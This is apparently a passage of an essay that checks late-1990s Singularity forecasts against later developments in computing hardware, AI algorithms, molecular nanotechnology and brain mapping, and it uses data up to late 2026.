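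### Peaking curves, spreading technologies and specialized machines

Chislenko doubted that anyone could find the right curve to extrapolate. In his comment for the exchange that Hanson organized, he recalled that forecasters had first worried about a population explosion, then plotted energy use, then expected rapid expansion into space, and had now turned to computer memory and speed. In his view, they chose the most exciting trend of the day each time, just as it was about to peak, and all of history then looked like preparation for it. He had once worked out with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

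In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a curve that fitted past world population well and reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Population growth had already slowed by the time Chislenko wrote, and he expected something similar with computers. He argued that if people could model a small insect's intelligence in 1998, a millionfold increase in memory and speed would only give them "a lot of very fast insects", unless they also found better ways to design minds.

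Vinge accepted that people pay most attention to whatever is about to peak, but replied that computing power was a special case because, unlike population and energy use, it had a plausible connection with superhuman intelligence. This is a reasonable defence of choosing computers, though it assumes the link between hardware and intelligence that Chislenko was questioning.

Sandberg asked whether technology advances faster than it spreads. If it spreads slowly enough, one small group could end up far ahead of everyone else, since getting one new tool early makes a group more likely to get the next one early. His evidence suggested the opposite, because new technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve and the curves had been getting steeper. For example, Swedes called the mobile phone the "yuppie's teddy bear" in the 1980s, but a sizeable part of the population owned one by the late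 1990s.

Sandberg also doubted that a small group could do everything by itself. As knowledge grows, a project needs specialists from more fields, so a group must be above a minimum size to keep developing technology indefinitely. He guessed that this minimum lay between the population of a small nation and the entire world economy. Nuclear weapons had not given the United States lasting control over other countries. He expected superintelligence and nanotechnology to arrive in the same way, after years of shared research, with rivals and early prototypes close behind. If he was right, a team like Yudkowsky's would not get far ahead of everyone else. The argument is weaker if a machine can do the missing specialists' work.

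Vinge thought that technology would spread even faster than Sandberg supposed. New systems would be so much better and so easy to install that people would have to adopt them, even after investing heavily in the old ones. He expected a new kind of third world, scattered through rich countries and perhaps differing from one city block to the next. He most feared a hard takeoff during an arms race, in which two states, each convinced that the first to build a superintelligence would win outright, would take enormous risks in the final hours.

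Nick Szabo, a computer scientist who had been on Hanson's list of invitees but did not comment at the time, set out his objection in a 2011 blog post. He argued that the modern economy works through extreme specialization and that computers had also specialized, taking over arithmetic, then accounting, then typesetting, each with its own period of exponential growth. In his view, intelligence in general had not grown that way, and he doubted that it existed as a single thing. Even if somebody built a general intelligence, he wrote, specialized machines would easily beat it in the market.

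Szabo also had a technical reason to expect no runaway. A program that learns by trial and error needs an accurate simulation of what it is learning about. Engineers can simulate electric circuits well, so programs had invented useful ones. Most of the world is much harder to simulate, so he expected progress there to be slow and uneven. In particular, a program would have no quick way to simulate how well a new version of itself would learn, so it would have to run each version to find out.

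The prediction about the market has fared badly. A single general-purpose language model can now write software, translate and answer medical questions, tasks that used to require separate programs. The point about simulation has held up better, since these models have improved fastest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer.

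## Did faster computers bring machine intelligence, or was software the obstacle?

The forecasts based on the price of computing all depended on software following hardware. Moravec thought the history of AI supported this, because he blamed the field's failures before 1990 on weak computers. But John McCarthy, who had named the field, told a reporter in 1977 that AI needed "conceptual breakthroughs". He said it required "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. He expected this to take between five and 500 years, according to Muehlhauser's (2016) study of old AI forecasts.

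The history of computer chess gives some support to both men. In 1957 Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years. Researchers already knew how to search through possible moves, but no machine was fast enough to beat Kasparov that way until Deep Blue, forty years later, so slow hardware explains much of the delay. But many of the early researchers had also believed that a program that mastered chess would expose the core of human intellect, and Deep Blue could only play chess.

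### Lanier's case against the optimists

Lanier (2000), a computer scientist known for his work on virtual reality, made the most thorough attack on Moravec and Kurzweil in *One Half a Manifesto*. He objected to a whole creed that he called "cybernetic totalism", which ended in the belief that computers would overwhelm humanity in about 2020. He did not dispute the hardware trend, and thought a computer a million times faster than his own might be a cheap consumer product in about thirty years. But he called it "the Great Shame of computer science" that programmers wrote hardly any better software as their machines got faster. If anything, he saw a reverse Moore's law, in which programs become slower and more bloated until they use up any gain from new hardware.

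Lanier's example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop. Around 1990 it took an hour, but by 2000 it ran overnight on a far faster laptop. He gave several reasons for the slowdown. With many algorithms, a problem twice as large takes much more than twice as long. The parts of a computer also improve at different rates, and the capacity of his hard disk had grown faster than the speed at which the laptop could read it. Large programs accumulate old code that people wrote at different times for different purposes. Above all he blamed "brittleness" ("Software breaks before it bends"), meaning that one small error can stop an entire program.

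Lanier also considered an approach close to the one AI later took. Some of his colleagues imagined running a neural network, a program loosely modelled on connected brain cells, until Moore's law made it big enough to have an insight and rewrite its own operating system. He replied that in every known example, the part of a system that can change quickly cannot change very much. Germs soon become resistant to a drug, but they would need a very long time to evolve into owls. He expected "a planet of helpdesks", where almost everyone works to keep software running.

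Lanier saw no evidence that Moore's law could outrun these problems "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements". Bohemian's *Jaron Lanier*, an interview in a Californian newspaper, omitted that qualification and summarized his view as being that code could not keep up with processing power and never would. The qualification matters a good deal to how one judges him now.

Some of the people he was attacking took him seriously. Dan Fabulich told the Extropians list that the essay was "a fantastically good piece of work", and Vinge had already worried about the same thing. Vinge's rule, Murphy's Counterpoint, was that software improves only with the logarithm of hardware, and in 1998 he remarked that ten thousand years of legacy software was "almost as intimidating as anything we are talking about". He also wrote stories set in a "Slow Zone", where technical progress levels off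 after a few hundred years and people look back on the 1990s as part of the "era of failed dreams".

### What happened to the hardware

Lanier was writing near the end of a long period in which old programs sped up without anyone changing them, because manufacturers kept raising the clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second. Clock speed rose about 800-fold, from about 5 million in IBM's first personal computer of 1981 to 3.8 billion in Intel's fastest desktop chip of late 2004. It less than doubled over the next twenty years. Smaller transistors had needed less voltage, so chips could run faster without getting hotter, but this stopped working around 2004. Intel cancelled its next design with a single processor, or core, and from 2005 manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several cores on each chip.

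A program that does one thing after another gains nothing from a second core. Graphics processors took the parallel approach much further. Engineers had designed them to draw video games, with hundreds and later thousands of simple units that do the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. In 2007 the chip company NVIDIA released tools that let scientists use them for other work. Neural networks consist almost entirely of this kind of arithmetic, but a program that reasons step by step with hand-written rules, like Yudkowsky's planned Aicore, would have gained much less from these processors. The hardware of the 2010s was cheaper and also suited one approach to AI better than its rivals, which none of the forecasts made around 2000 allowed for.

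The performance per dollar of graphics processors kept improving exponentially, though more slowly than the forecasters had expected. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, found that for models released between 2006 and 2021, performance per dollar doubled every 2.07 years for the types common in machine learning and every 2.95 years for the fastest ones. For chips sold since 2023, Epoch AI estimates that it has risen 49 percent a year, doubling every 1.7 years. NVIDIA's GB300 of 2025 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 of 2016 but delivers roughly 200 times the performance, a 37-fold improvement per dollar.

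Kurzweil's curve required a doubling every 11 months by 2023, and he expected the doubling time to keep shrinking. It has instead stayed near two years, the figure Moravec gave for the period after the Second World War. This is the clearest failure in the hardware forecasts, because acceleration distinguished Kurzweil's law from an ordinary exponential trend.

Part of the recent improvement also comes from using less precise arithmetic. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2026) tracks calculations on 32-bit numbers but notes that AI training usually uses lower precision, which is faster. Epoch AI's newer estimate adjusts for precision by counting bit-operations, the number of operations multiplied by the number of bits in each number.

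### When $1,000 bought a brain

At the end of 2025 the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second. With 8-bit numbers, which are common in AI, $1,000 therefore bought

1,000 × 1.4 × 10¹² ÷ 8 ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁴ operations per second

Moravec estimated the brain's computing power at 10¹⁴ instructions per second. Epoch AI's quarterly figures show $1,000 worth of chip reaching that speed at about the start of 2025 with 8-bit numbers, or in 2026 with 16-bit numbers if the trend continued. Both dates fall within the decade he had named. The comparison somewhat overstates the hardware's performance, because it uses peak speeds for the chip alone, whereas Moravec was thinking of a complete computer. He also counted ordinary processor instructions, many of which do more than one 8-bit multiplication. Nor could anyone buy such a chip for $1,000, since Epoch AI's *Topic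 Overview* (2026) puts the price at tens of thousands of dollars. But $1,000 in 1998 was worth about $2,000 in 2025, and adjusting for this would move the date more than a year earlier.

In 2001 Kurzweil estimated the human brain's capacity at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power in about 2023. At the end of 2025, $1,000 bought less than a hundredth of it. Closing the gap would take 6.8 more doublings, or nearly twelve years at the present pace.

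Supercomputers passed the brain estimates much earlier. China's Tianhe-2 exceeded Kurzweil's figure in 2013, and Summit, in Tennessee, passed Bostrom's upper bound in 2018.

| Estimate | Operations per second | Machine | Forecast | Reached | AI at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, lower | 10¹⁴ | best supercomputer | 2004–2008 | 2005 | a robot car drove 132 miles through desert |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | best supercomputer | 2010 | 2013 | networks named objects in photographs |
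| Bostrom, upper | 10¹⁷ | best supercomputer | 2015–2024 | 2018 | networks answered questions about a given paragraph |
| Moravec | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 of hardware | 2020s | about 2025 | models answered most questions on a PhD-level science test |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | $1,000 of hardware | about 2023 | about 2037 at the present pace | – |

Moravec's crossing closely matches the state of AI. On 31 January 2025 OpenAI released a model that could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that it cost 30 cents a question.

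But the match is partly luck, because speed was the wrong quantity to forecast. The main limit on a neural network's developers is the total number of operations they can run while training it. Training a large model in 2026 takes up to about 10²⁶ operations. Moravec's $1,000 machine, at 10¹⁴ operations per second, would need about 32,000 years to do that many. AI companies instead ran tens of thousands of chips in parallel for months.

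Moravec had ruled this out because hiring a person would be cheaper. That argument fails when a skill is expensive to train into a machine but almost free to copy, because one training run can serve millions of customers. Companies have spent far more than he imagined. By Epoch AI's estimates, sales of AI chips rose from about $4 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Spending grew about 16-fold and price-performance grew 2.5-fold, so the computing power sold per quarter grew about 40-fold.

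### From writing programs to training them

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength. Programmers choose the layout and set the strengths to random values. A training program then feeds in examples, compares the network's output with the right answers, and uses a procedure called backpropagation to calculate how a small change in each strength would alter the error. It adjusts every strength slightly to reduce the error and repeats the process, billions of times if necessary.

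The method was old and had been out of favour for long periods. A 1969 book by Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple networks could not do certain things, and funding for the field dwindled to almost nothing, according to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes. Backpropagation became well known in the 1980s, but as late as 1998 Bostrom expected little from it.

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, trained a network with 60 million adjustable numbers on 1.2 million labelled photographs. They entered it in a contest that gave programs five guesses at the main object in a new picture. It missed 15 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for the best rival. Training took less than a week on two graphics cards that cost about $500 each and were made for video games. Together the cards could do about 3 × 10¹² operations per second,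 a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for a brain.

The next important step was a design called the transformer, which researchers at Google published in 2017. Earlier networks for language had read a text one word at a time. A transformer can process all the words of a training passage at once, so it makes much better use of parallel chips. Developers train it first to predict the next piece of text, on a large part of everything people have written online. In a second stage, reinforcement learning, they reward it for good answers. This stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as assistants, as Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes it. (Jared Kaplan is the chief science officer of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.)

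Developers built the systems that succeeded without writing a theory of how the mind works or copying the design from a brain scan. None of those systems descended from Yudkowsky's programming language or reasoning framework. Moravec's remarks on learning in robot vision came closest to describing what happened.

Lanier's argument about fast and slow layers also failed here. In a neural network, the connection strengths change quickly while the surrounding code hardly changes, which is the arrangement he distrusted. But the strengths can represent such a wide range of behaviour that the same code can produce a translator, a programmer or a chemistry tutor. Lanier was more accurate about software's brittleness than about its future. He had complained that software "demands perfection in a universe that prefers statistics", and the programs that succeeded were statistical ones, in which a small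 error in one number usually makes little difference.

Lanier's complaint about bottlenecks still applies, even to AI. Epoch AI warns that a chip can perform well below its specifications in practice, partly because of how fast data moves between memory and processors. His laptop had the same problem.

### Vinge's sign and Vinge's rule

Vinge listed unpredictable, "biological" methods as a sign of a coming Singularity, and training a neural network fits that description fairly well. Its makers set the goal and supply the data, but they do not specify what the finished program will do. They find out by experiment, as a zoologist might with an unfamiliar animal. METR, which runs such experiments, has found that they are getting more difficult. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant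 to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

Vinge was some years early. The largest computers of 2008 to 2013, the period he had in mind, mostly ran conventional simulations. The likeness to biology also has limits. Lanier had pointed out that more than a decade of work on software that evolves by Darwinian selection had done nothing for software in general. Backpropagation differs from evolution because it calculates which changes will help before making them, rather than trying changes blindly and keeping the ones that help. Every network also still depends on a great deal of ordinary deterministic engineering. Still, Vinge identified the right development fourteen years before it produced its first famous result.

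His other idea, Murphy's Counterpoint, has had a stranger fate. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They assumed that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between the model's capability and the test's difficulty, and estimated both from 1,324 results. GPT-4, from March 2023, comes out at 1.60 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 2.65. The researchers then compared capability, C, with the number of operations used in training, F, and described the relation as

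C = k × ln F + b

where b stands for the quality of the algorithms. Apart from b, this is Vinge's rule.

They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, each with several sizes trained by the same recipe. The average was 0.168, so one doubling adds 0.168 × ln 2, or about 0.12 units. With unchanged algorithms, going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would have taken roughly 500 times as much computing.

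Vinge had imagined that such a law would prevent a Singularity. Whether it would depends on the unit. Another way to measure a model is its time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes about half the time. Ho and colleagues found that the time horizon grows exponentially with their capability score, by a factor of e^3.69, or 40, for each unit. Combining the two relations gives

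time horizon ∝ F^(3.69 × 0.168) = F^0.62

On this measure, each doubling of computing increases the length of task a model can manage by 54 percent. Murphy's Counterpoint therefore fails here, though it holds for the same machines on the other scale. Vinge did not specify how to measure a program's effectiveness, and whether the rule is discouraging depends on that choice.

### Computing against algorithms

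The formula also allows a rough division of credit. The best models have gained about 0.55 units a year. Ho and colleagues estimate that about 0.30 of this comes from better algorithms, meaning that capability would have risen by that much even if nobody had used more computing. Put differently, the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of

e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6 each year

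The other 0.25 units require training runs to grow about 4.5-fold a year. Cheaper chips account for only a factor of 1.5, based on Epoch AI's estimate of 49 percent a year. The remaining factor of 3 has to come from bigger budgets and longer runs.

| Source of progress | Yearly factor | Units per year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | 6 | 0.30 | 54% |
| Bigger budgets and longer runs | 3 | 0.19 | 34% |
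| Cheaper computing | 1.5 | 0.07 | 12% |

The forecasters of 2000 extrapolated only the last row. Its share is the most reliable number in the table, because it ranges only from 9 to 15 percent across the three Llama generations. The split between the other two rows is very uncertain, because the yearly factor for algorithms could be anywhere from 1 to 50, and their contribution anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 units.

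Prices give an independent check. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) finds that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. Roodman and Bye compare this to a $50,000 car that costs $296 two years later. If hardware becomes only 1.5 times better value each year, it explains about a sixth of the fall in benchmark costs on a logarithmic scale. AI software has been improving several times faster than chips, so the claim that code would never keep up with processing power was badly wrong about AI.

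Kaplan, an AI company insider, says that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. backslashN (2026) adds in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, that this total includes reinforcement learning. A commenter replied that the largest models could still have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

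Kaplan's data also include models that did almost equally well in the first stage of training, usually measured by pretraining loss, which shows how well the raw network predicts text. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149. The difference came from reinforcement learning. Better algorithms can't take all the credit, because reinforcement learning also uses computing power and the companies tested their models under different conditions.

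Progress has also sped up at a time when chip improvement had not. Ho and colleagues found that the yearly gain of the best models roughly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units. Between early 2023 and the middle of 2024, the price-performance of AI chips rose by only 6 percent a year. Their method also detects acceleration about 38 percent of the time in artificial data that contains none. But Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) reported strong evidence of acceleration on three out of four measures, and attributed it to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. This new way to train and use networks did not depend on a new kind of chip.

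Computing power still matters. Even if someone in 1997 had known how to train a model of 2026, the fastest supercomputer of that year, running nonstop for a year, would have done only about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations, two million times fewer than 10²⁶. By the formula above, that shortfall lowers capability by 2.4 units, more than twice the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The real loss would probably have been greater, because many of the best ideas work well only at scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) gives an invented example in which a design saves 10 percent of the computing in a run of 10²⁰ operations and three-quarters of it in a run of 10²⁵. Nobody testing such a design on the computers of 1997 would have thought it worth keeping. Researchers also need computing to find out which ideas work, and Kaplan still calls it "perhaps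 the most important resource" for AI research.

### What models can do in late 2026, and whose premise that supports

As of December 2026, a single general-purpose model can write software, pass exams meant for PhD students and do original work in mathematics. By Ho and colleagues' conversion, GPT-5 could handle tasks that take a person about three hours. Their trend suggests about 45 hours for the best models of December 2026, which is more than an ordinary working week. Just under 18 months after OpenAI's model scored 75 percent on the science exam, the company released GPT-5.6 Luna, which did as well for a small fraction of the price. In the first week of December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The same week, according to Radar Digital, Google DeepMind used AI to turn thousands of scientific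 papers into code that a computer can check.

Of the positions people held around 2000, Moravec's has the most support. Cheap computing did shrink the software problem, at about the level of hardware he had predicted, but he was wrong to assume that the ideas would follow automatically. Supercomputers could run networks on the scale of his brain estimate from 2005, yet it took about two decades and several inventions before any machine ran anything resembling general intelligence. Kurzweil shared Moravec's premise, but his projection of computing growth was less accurate and he expected the wrong route to machine intelligence. Lanier was right about the software of his day, and the careful version of his claim stands, since backpropagation on graphics cards, the transformer and reinforcement learning on language models are reasonable candidates for his "unforeseen intellectual achievements".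 McCarthy's order, Einsteins first and Manhattan Project second, also describes the period after 2012 rather well, although the breakthroughs also required $1,000 worth of graphics cards.

How much of the later progress came from ideas is unsettled, because the companies changed their algorithms and their budgets at the same time. Training models with old methods at modern scale, and with modern methods at 2012 scale, would separate the two effects. If the modern methods are far better even in small runs, researchers could have had them earlier and software was the obstacle. If they are better only in large runs, they could not have helped until the hardware was available. Davidson has asked AI companies to publish measurements that would help, and OpenAI and Anthropic released their first long-run curves of pretraining loss in November and December 2026. A harsher test would come if a company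 or country lost access to new chips. Its models should still improve by about 0.3 units a year on Ho and colleagues' central estimate, a little over half the usual pace.

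## Did takeoff depend on nanotechnology, brain scanning or enhanced humans?

AI companies built their current models with conventional chips, large amounts of text and ordinary programmers. Around 2000, many people expected that AI would also require computers made with nanotechnology, a design taken from a scanned brain, or enhanced humans clever enough to write the program. None of these technologies was ready in time to help, and AI is now speeding up research on some of them.

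### Drexler's assemblers

Drexler proposed molecular nanotechnology in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. The technology's central device was the assembler, a machine that positions a reactive molecule so that it bonds where the designer wants. Chemists call this mechanosynthesis because mechanical movement determines where the reaction happens. Drexler expected assemblers to build almost anything without pollution, greatly extend human life and open up the solar system, as Baum (2003) recounts in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. He also warned that assemblers able to copy themselves could threaten all life on Earth.

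Drexler expected such factories to be productive because smaller parts can move back and forth more often. If a mechanical arm is a millionth of the usual length and its tip moves at the usual speed, it completes a million times as many strokes per second. A factory made of such arms could therefore process a million times as much material for its weight. In his 1992 technical book, *Nanosystems*, Drexler analyzed heat, quantum uncertainty and component failure, and concluded that none of them ruled the machines out.

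The Extropians expected nanotechnology to make most of their other hopes possible. In *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, Hibbert, Eder and colleagues listed computers millions of times denser and faster than those of the 1990s, robots that repair DNA inside cells, and desktop factories that copy themselves within hours. The FAQ also relied on nanotechnology to provide both the scanner and the computer for uploading. It said these abilities could be as little as ten years away, though the contributor who wrote that answer guessed 20 or 25.

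### Why it looked close in 1999

The optimism had some basis in laboratory work. Physicists at IBM invented the scanning tunnelling microscope in the early 1980s. It moves a very sharp tip over a surface and measures a tiny electric current between them, which reveals single atoms. The tip can also move atoms. In 1990 Donald Eigler and Erhard Schweizer, also at IBM, published a picture of the letters "IBM" spelled out in 35 xenon atoms.

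*Will the Real Nanotech Please Stand Up?* (MIT Technology Review, March 1999) reported a transistor made from a single carbon molecule, a rotating wheel made from another, and an abacus whose beads were balls of 60 carbon atoms. But most researchers who did such experiments rejected Drexler's conclusions. Eigler called his ideas "nanofanciful notions", and Mark Reed of Yale said that no experiment had confirmed any of them. According to one estimate in the article, building a single computer chip atom by atom with the microscopes of the time would take 1,000 years. Even Drexler's supporters conceded that his vision was decades away. Yudkowsky, who gave even odds of nanotechnology by 2010, was therefore more optimistic than many people in the field.

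Pushing xenon atoms across cold metal was also weak evidence for assemblers. The atoms only rested on the surface, whereas an assembler has to make and break strong chemical bonds in a chosen order.

The other sign was Zyvex, a company that Jim Von Ehr founded in Texas to build an assembler, after making a fortune from desktop-publishing software. D Magazine's *The Nano Revolution* reports that Zyvex's first employee, a physicist, started in July 1997 in a single room with one microscope. Foresight Institute's *Zyvex profiled by Forbes* reports that Von Ehr soon had ten powerful microscopes and a 20,000-square-foot factory, and that he planned to double his staff every year. Yudkowsky took the company seriously enough to recommend in his plan that Singularitarians introduce themselves to "Zyvex and co." in advance, so that they would have access when the breakthrough came.

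The breakthrough did not come, and in March 2004 Von Ehr announced a new ten-year plan for an assembler, according to Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), and admitted that an earlier plan had been more ambitious. By 2006 Zyvex had raised over $40 million, much of it from Von Ehr himself, and was selling laboratory tools and a carbon-nanotube additive that made bicycle handlebars lighter. Von Ehr told D Magazine that he was sometimes frustrated with the pace. When he asked his scientists for a machine that could assemble the parts of a similar machine, they asked what the parts should look like, and he did not know.

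Years before, the Extropian FAQ had included one explanation from Tim May, a former Intel physicist. He argued that the main barrier was finding profitable uses for the intermediate steps, so that each one could pay for the next. Chipmakers could do this because every generation of chips found buyers, but Zyvex's profitable products did not lead towards an assembler.

### The government programme and the quarrel over assemblers

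The US government funded a broader kind of nanotechnology. Its best-known advocate was Richard Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in chemistry for discovering 60-atom carbon balls. According to Zyvex Labs, he told Congress in June 1999 that nanotechnology's effect on people's lives would at least equal that of microelectronics, medical imaging, computer-aided engineering and artificial polymers combined. President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000. It has since spent more than $40 billion, mostly on materials, electronics, medicine and instruments.

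Smalley wanted atomic precision too, but thought assemblers were impossible. He explained why in *Scientific American* in September 2001, and Finney posted the main passages to the Extropians list. A chemical bond depends on all the atoms around it, so Smalley argued that a robot placing one atom must also control its neighbours. It would need an arm for each of them, all working in a space about a nanometre (a billionth of a metre) across. The arms are made of atoms too, so they would not fit. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. In the "sticky fingers" problem, the atom would cling to the arm that carried it. He concluded that self-copying mechanical robots of this size "are simply not possible in our world".

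Drexler's supporters suspected that Smalley had a political motive. In April 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy published a widely read warning about self-copying machines, and the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, says Smalley dismissed the danger to protect research funding. Smalley did worry about public support, but he had already described both problems in a 1997 interview, the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*. Neither Joy's article nor the government programme existed then, so he did not invent the problems in response to them.

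Drexler replied in an open letter in 2003, and *Chemical & Engineering News* printed it that December with three further letters. He said he had never proposed fingers that control individual atoms. An assembler would position whole reactive molecules, whose bonds hold their atoms in place. Enzymes work without such fingers, and so do ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins in living cells.

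Smalley argued that enzymes work in water and so cannot make anything that water would destroy, nor can they make silicon crystals or steel. He asked Drexler to describe the chemistry he had in mind if it was as precise as that of enzymes but worked without water, since such a chemistry had "eluded us for centuries". Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Computers would control tiny conveyors and arms that brought molecules together in a vacuum. Most side reactions would not occur because the machinery would keep apart molecules that were not meant to react. He expected about a million operations per second, as reliable as the switching in a computer.

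In his last letter, Smalley compared chemistry to love, since pushing a boy and a girl together does not make them fall for each other. He argued that atoms have to follow a particular path through a reaction, and that pushing them gives little control over it. He granted that a robot arm would cause some reaction, but "most of the time it won't be the reaction you want". He expected the reactions that worked reliably to form "a very, very short list".

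The two men were partly arguing about different things. Freitas and Merkle pointed out in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that both finger problems are objections to mechanosynthesis and do not directly bear on whether a machine can copy itself. Smalley's claim about water was his weakest. In a June 2004 letter, reprinted in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler wrote that he had found no scientist willing to endorse it. Smalley's question about which reactions would work was much better, and only experiments could answer it.

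While the letters were going to press, Congress passed a law that expanded the government programme and asked for a study of "molecular self-assembly". The National Research Council delivered it in 2006. The reviewers took Drexler's calculations seriously but concluded that nobody could yet predict the range of reactions, error rates or speed of the kind of factory he proposed. They recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations. This was a fair judgement, and it left open both what assemblers could do and how dangerous they would be. Some public money followed, including US Department of Energy support for work on a tool for three-dimensional mechanosynthesis.

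### Mechanosynthesis in 2026

The best demonstrations so far came in 2026 from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company that is owned by a banknote printer and has Canadian government funding. Freitas and Merkle are among the authors, as is the chemist Damian Allis, who according to Future Timeline (2026) had worked on the theory for over 22 years before there was an experiment to report.

*Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2026) describes CBN's method, which reverses the usual positions of the microscope's tip and sample. In an ordinary instrument, nobody controls the exact arrangement of atoms at the end of the metal tip. CBN instead stands identical tool molecules on a flat surface and lowers a flat-ended silicon chip over them. Each molecule acts as a tip for viewing the chip and carries material for building on it.

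Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used a small cage-shaped molecule with three legs and a pair of carbon atoms on top. They worked in a vacuum at 4 kelvin, or −269 °C. To place one carbon pair, they took the following steps:

1. They removed two hydrogen atoms from the chip's hydrogen-coated surface with pulses of voltage, which left two reactive spots.
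2. Another pulse knocked a protective iodine atom off the tool, so that its carbon pair became reactive too.
3. They switched the voltage off and brought the chip closer in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre, taking an image after each step, until the carbon bonded to the silicon.
4. They pulled the chip away. The bond between the carbon pair and the tool broke, and the pair settled across the two reactive spots.

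This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 percent. The team placed nine pairs, 18 atoms in all, in the shape of an X. They also added second pairs on top of the first to make chains of four carbon atoms, a structure that nobody had reported before. Building two such chains side by side takes four transfers, which succeeded 93, 97, 92 and 84 percent of the time. The chance of getting all four right in a row is

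0.93 × 0.97 × 0.92 × 0.84 ≈ 0.70

These experiments largely settle the 2003 argument. Mechanosynthesis works without water and without a separate manipulator for each atom. Carbon does stick to the tool, as Smalley said it would, but the tool can hold it by a bond that breaks at the right moment.

Smalley's point that a push usually produces the wrong reaction was closer to the truth. In the company's other paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), the researchers tried the same tool on bare silicon without first preparing reactive spots. It delivered its carbon in only 107 of 197 attempts, and often tore a silicon atom out of the surface instead. The researchers then shortened the tool's legs and replaced one of its germanium atoms with carbon, which holds the carbon pair more tightly. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts, 100 of them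 at 77 kelvin, a much easier temperature to maintain. So chemists can control the outcome by how they design the tool and prepare the site, as Drexler had argued.

His other claims are still far from realized. Few reactions are reliable so far, and each transfer requires a series of separate images, whereas he expected a million operations per second. The error rate is an even bigger obstacle. At a 93 percent success rate per step, a structure that needs 100 steps would come out perfect about once in 1,400 attempts. An even chance of completing a million steps without correction requires an error rate below one in 1.4 million. Blue and colleagues have begun to correct errors by picking up stray silicon atoms, but the longest sequence they report removed only about ten. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* is right to distinguish these experiments from an assembler, since no machine today can build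 another machine this way, let alone a copy of itself.

AI's progress did not depend on molecular nanotechnology. In 1999 MIT Technology Review reported that conventional transistors leaked electrons "like sieves" at the smallest scales, and that circuits made from single molecules might replace them. Chipmakers instead changed the transistor's shape and materials and kept patterning it with light. The chips that train today's AI models contain parts only nanometres thick, but manufacturers make them by depositing and etching whole layers of material, rather than assembling them molecule by molecule.

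### Uploading: scanning, tracing and simulating

Uploading a brain would require scanning the tissue finely enough to see every connection, tracing each neuron through the images to map the wiring, and then running a simulation in which every neuron behaves like the original.

The Extropian FAQ imagined uploading a living person's mind. Nanotechnology would provide a scanner that left the brain unharmed, or tiny computers would replace the neurons one at a time while the person stayed conscious. Researchers have used a cruder method on dead animals. They preserve the brain, cut it into slices less than a thousandth as thick as a hair, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes.

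| Wiring map | Published | Neurons | Synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm, whole nervous system | 1986 | 302 | about 7,000 |
| Fruit-fly larva, whole brain | 2023 | 3,016 | 548,000 |
| Adult fruit fly, whole brain | 2024 | 139,255 | about 50 million |
| Mouse, one cubic millimetre of visual cortex | 2025 | about 84,000 | 523 million |
| Human brain (estimate, not mapped) | – | 86 billion | about 100 trillion |

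A human brain has about 620,000 times as many neurons as the fly's and two million times as many synapses. The images of the mouse sample took up 1,600 terabytes. A human brain has over a million times the sample's volume, so images of it at the same resolution would take up roughly two billion terabytes.

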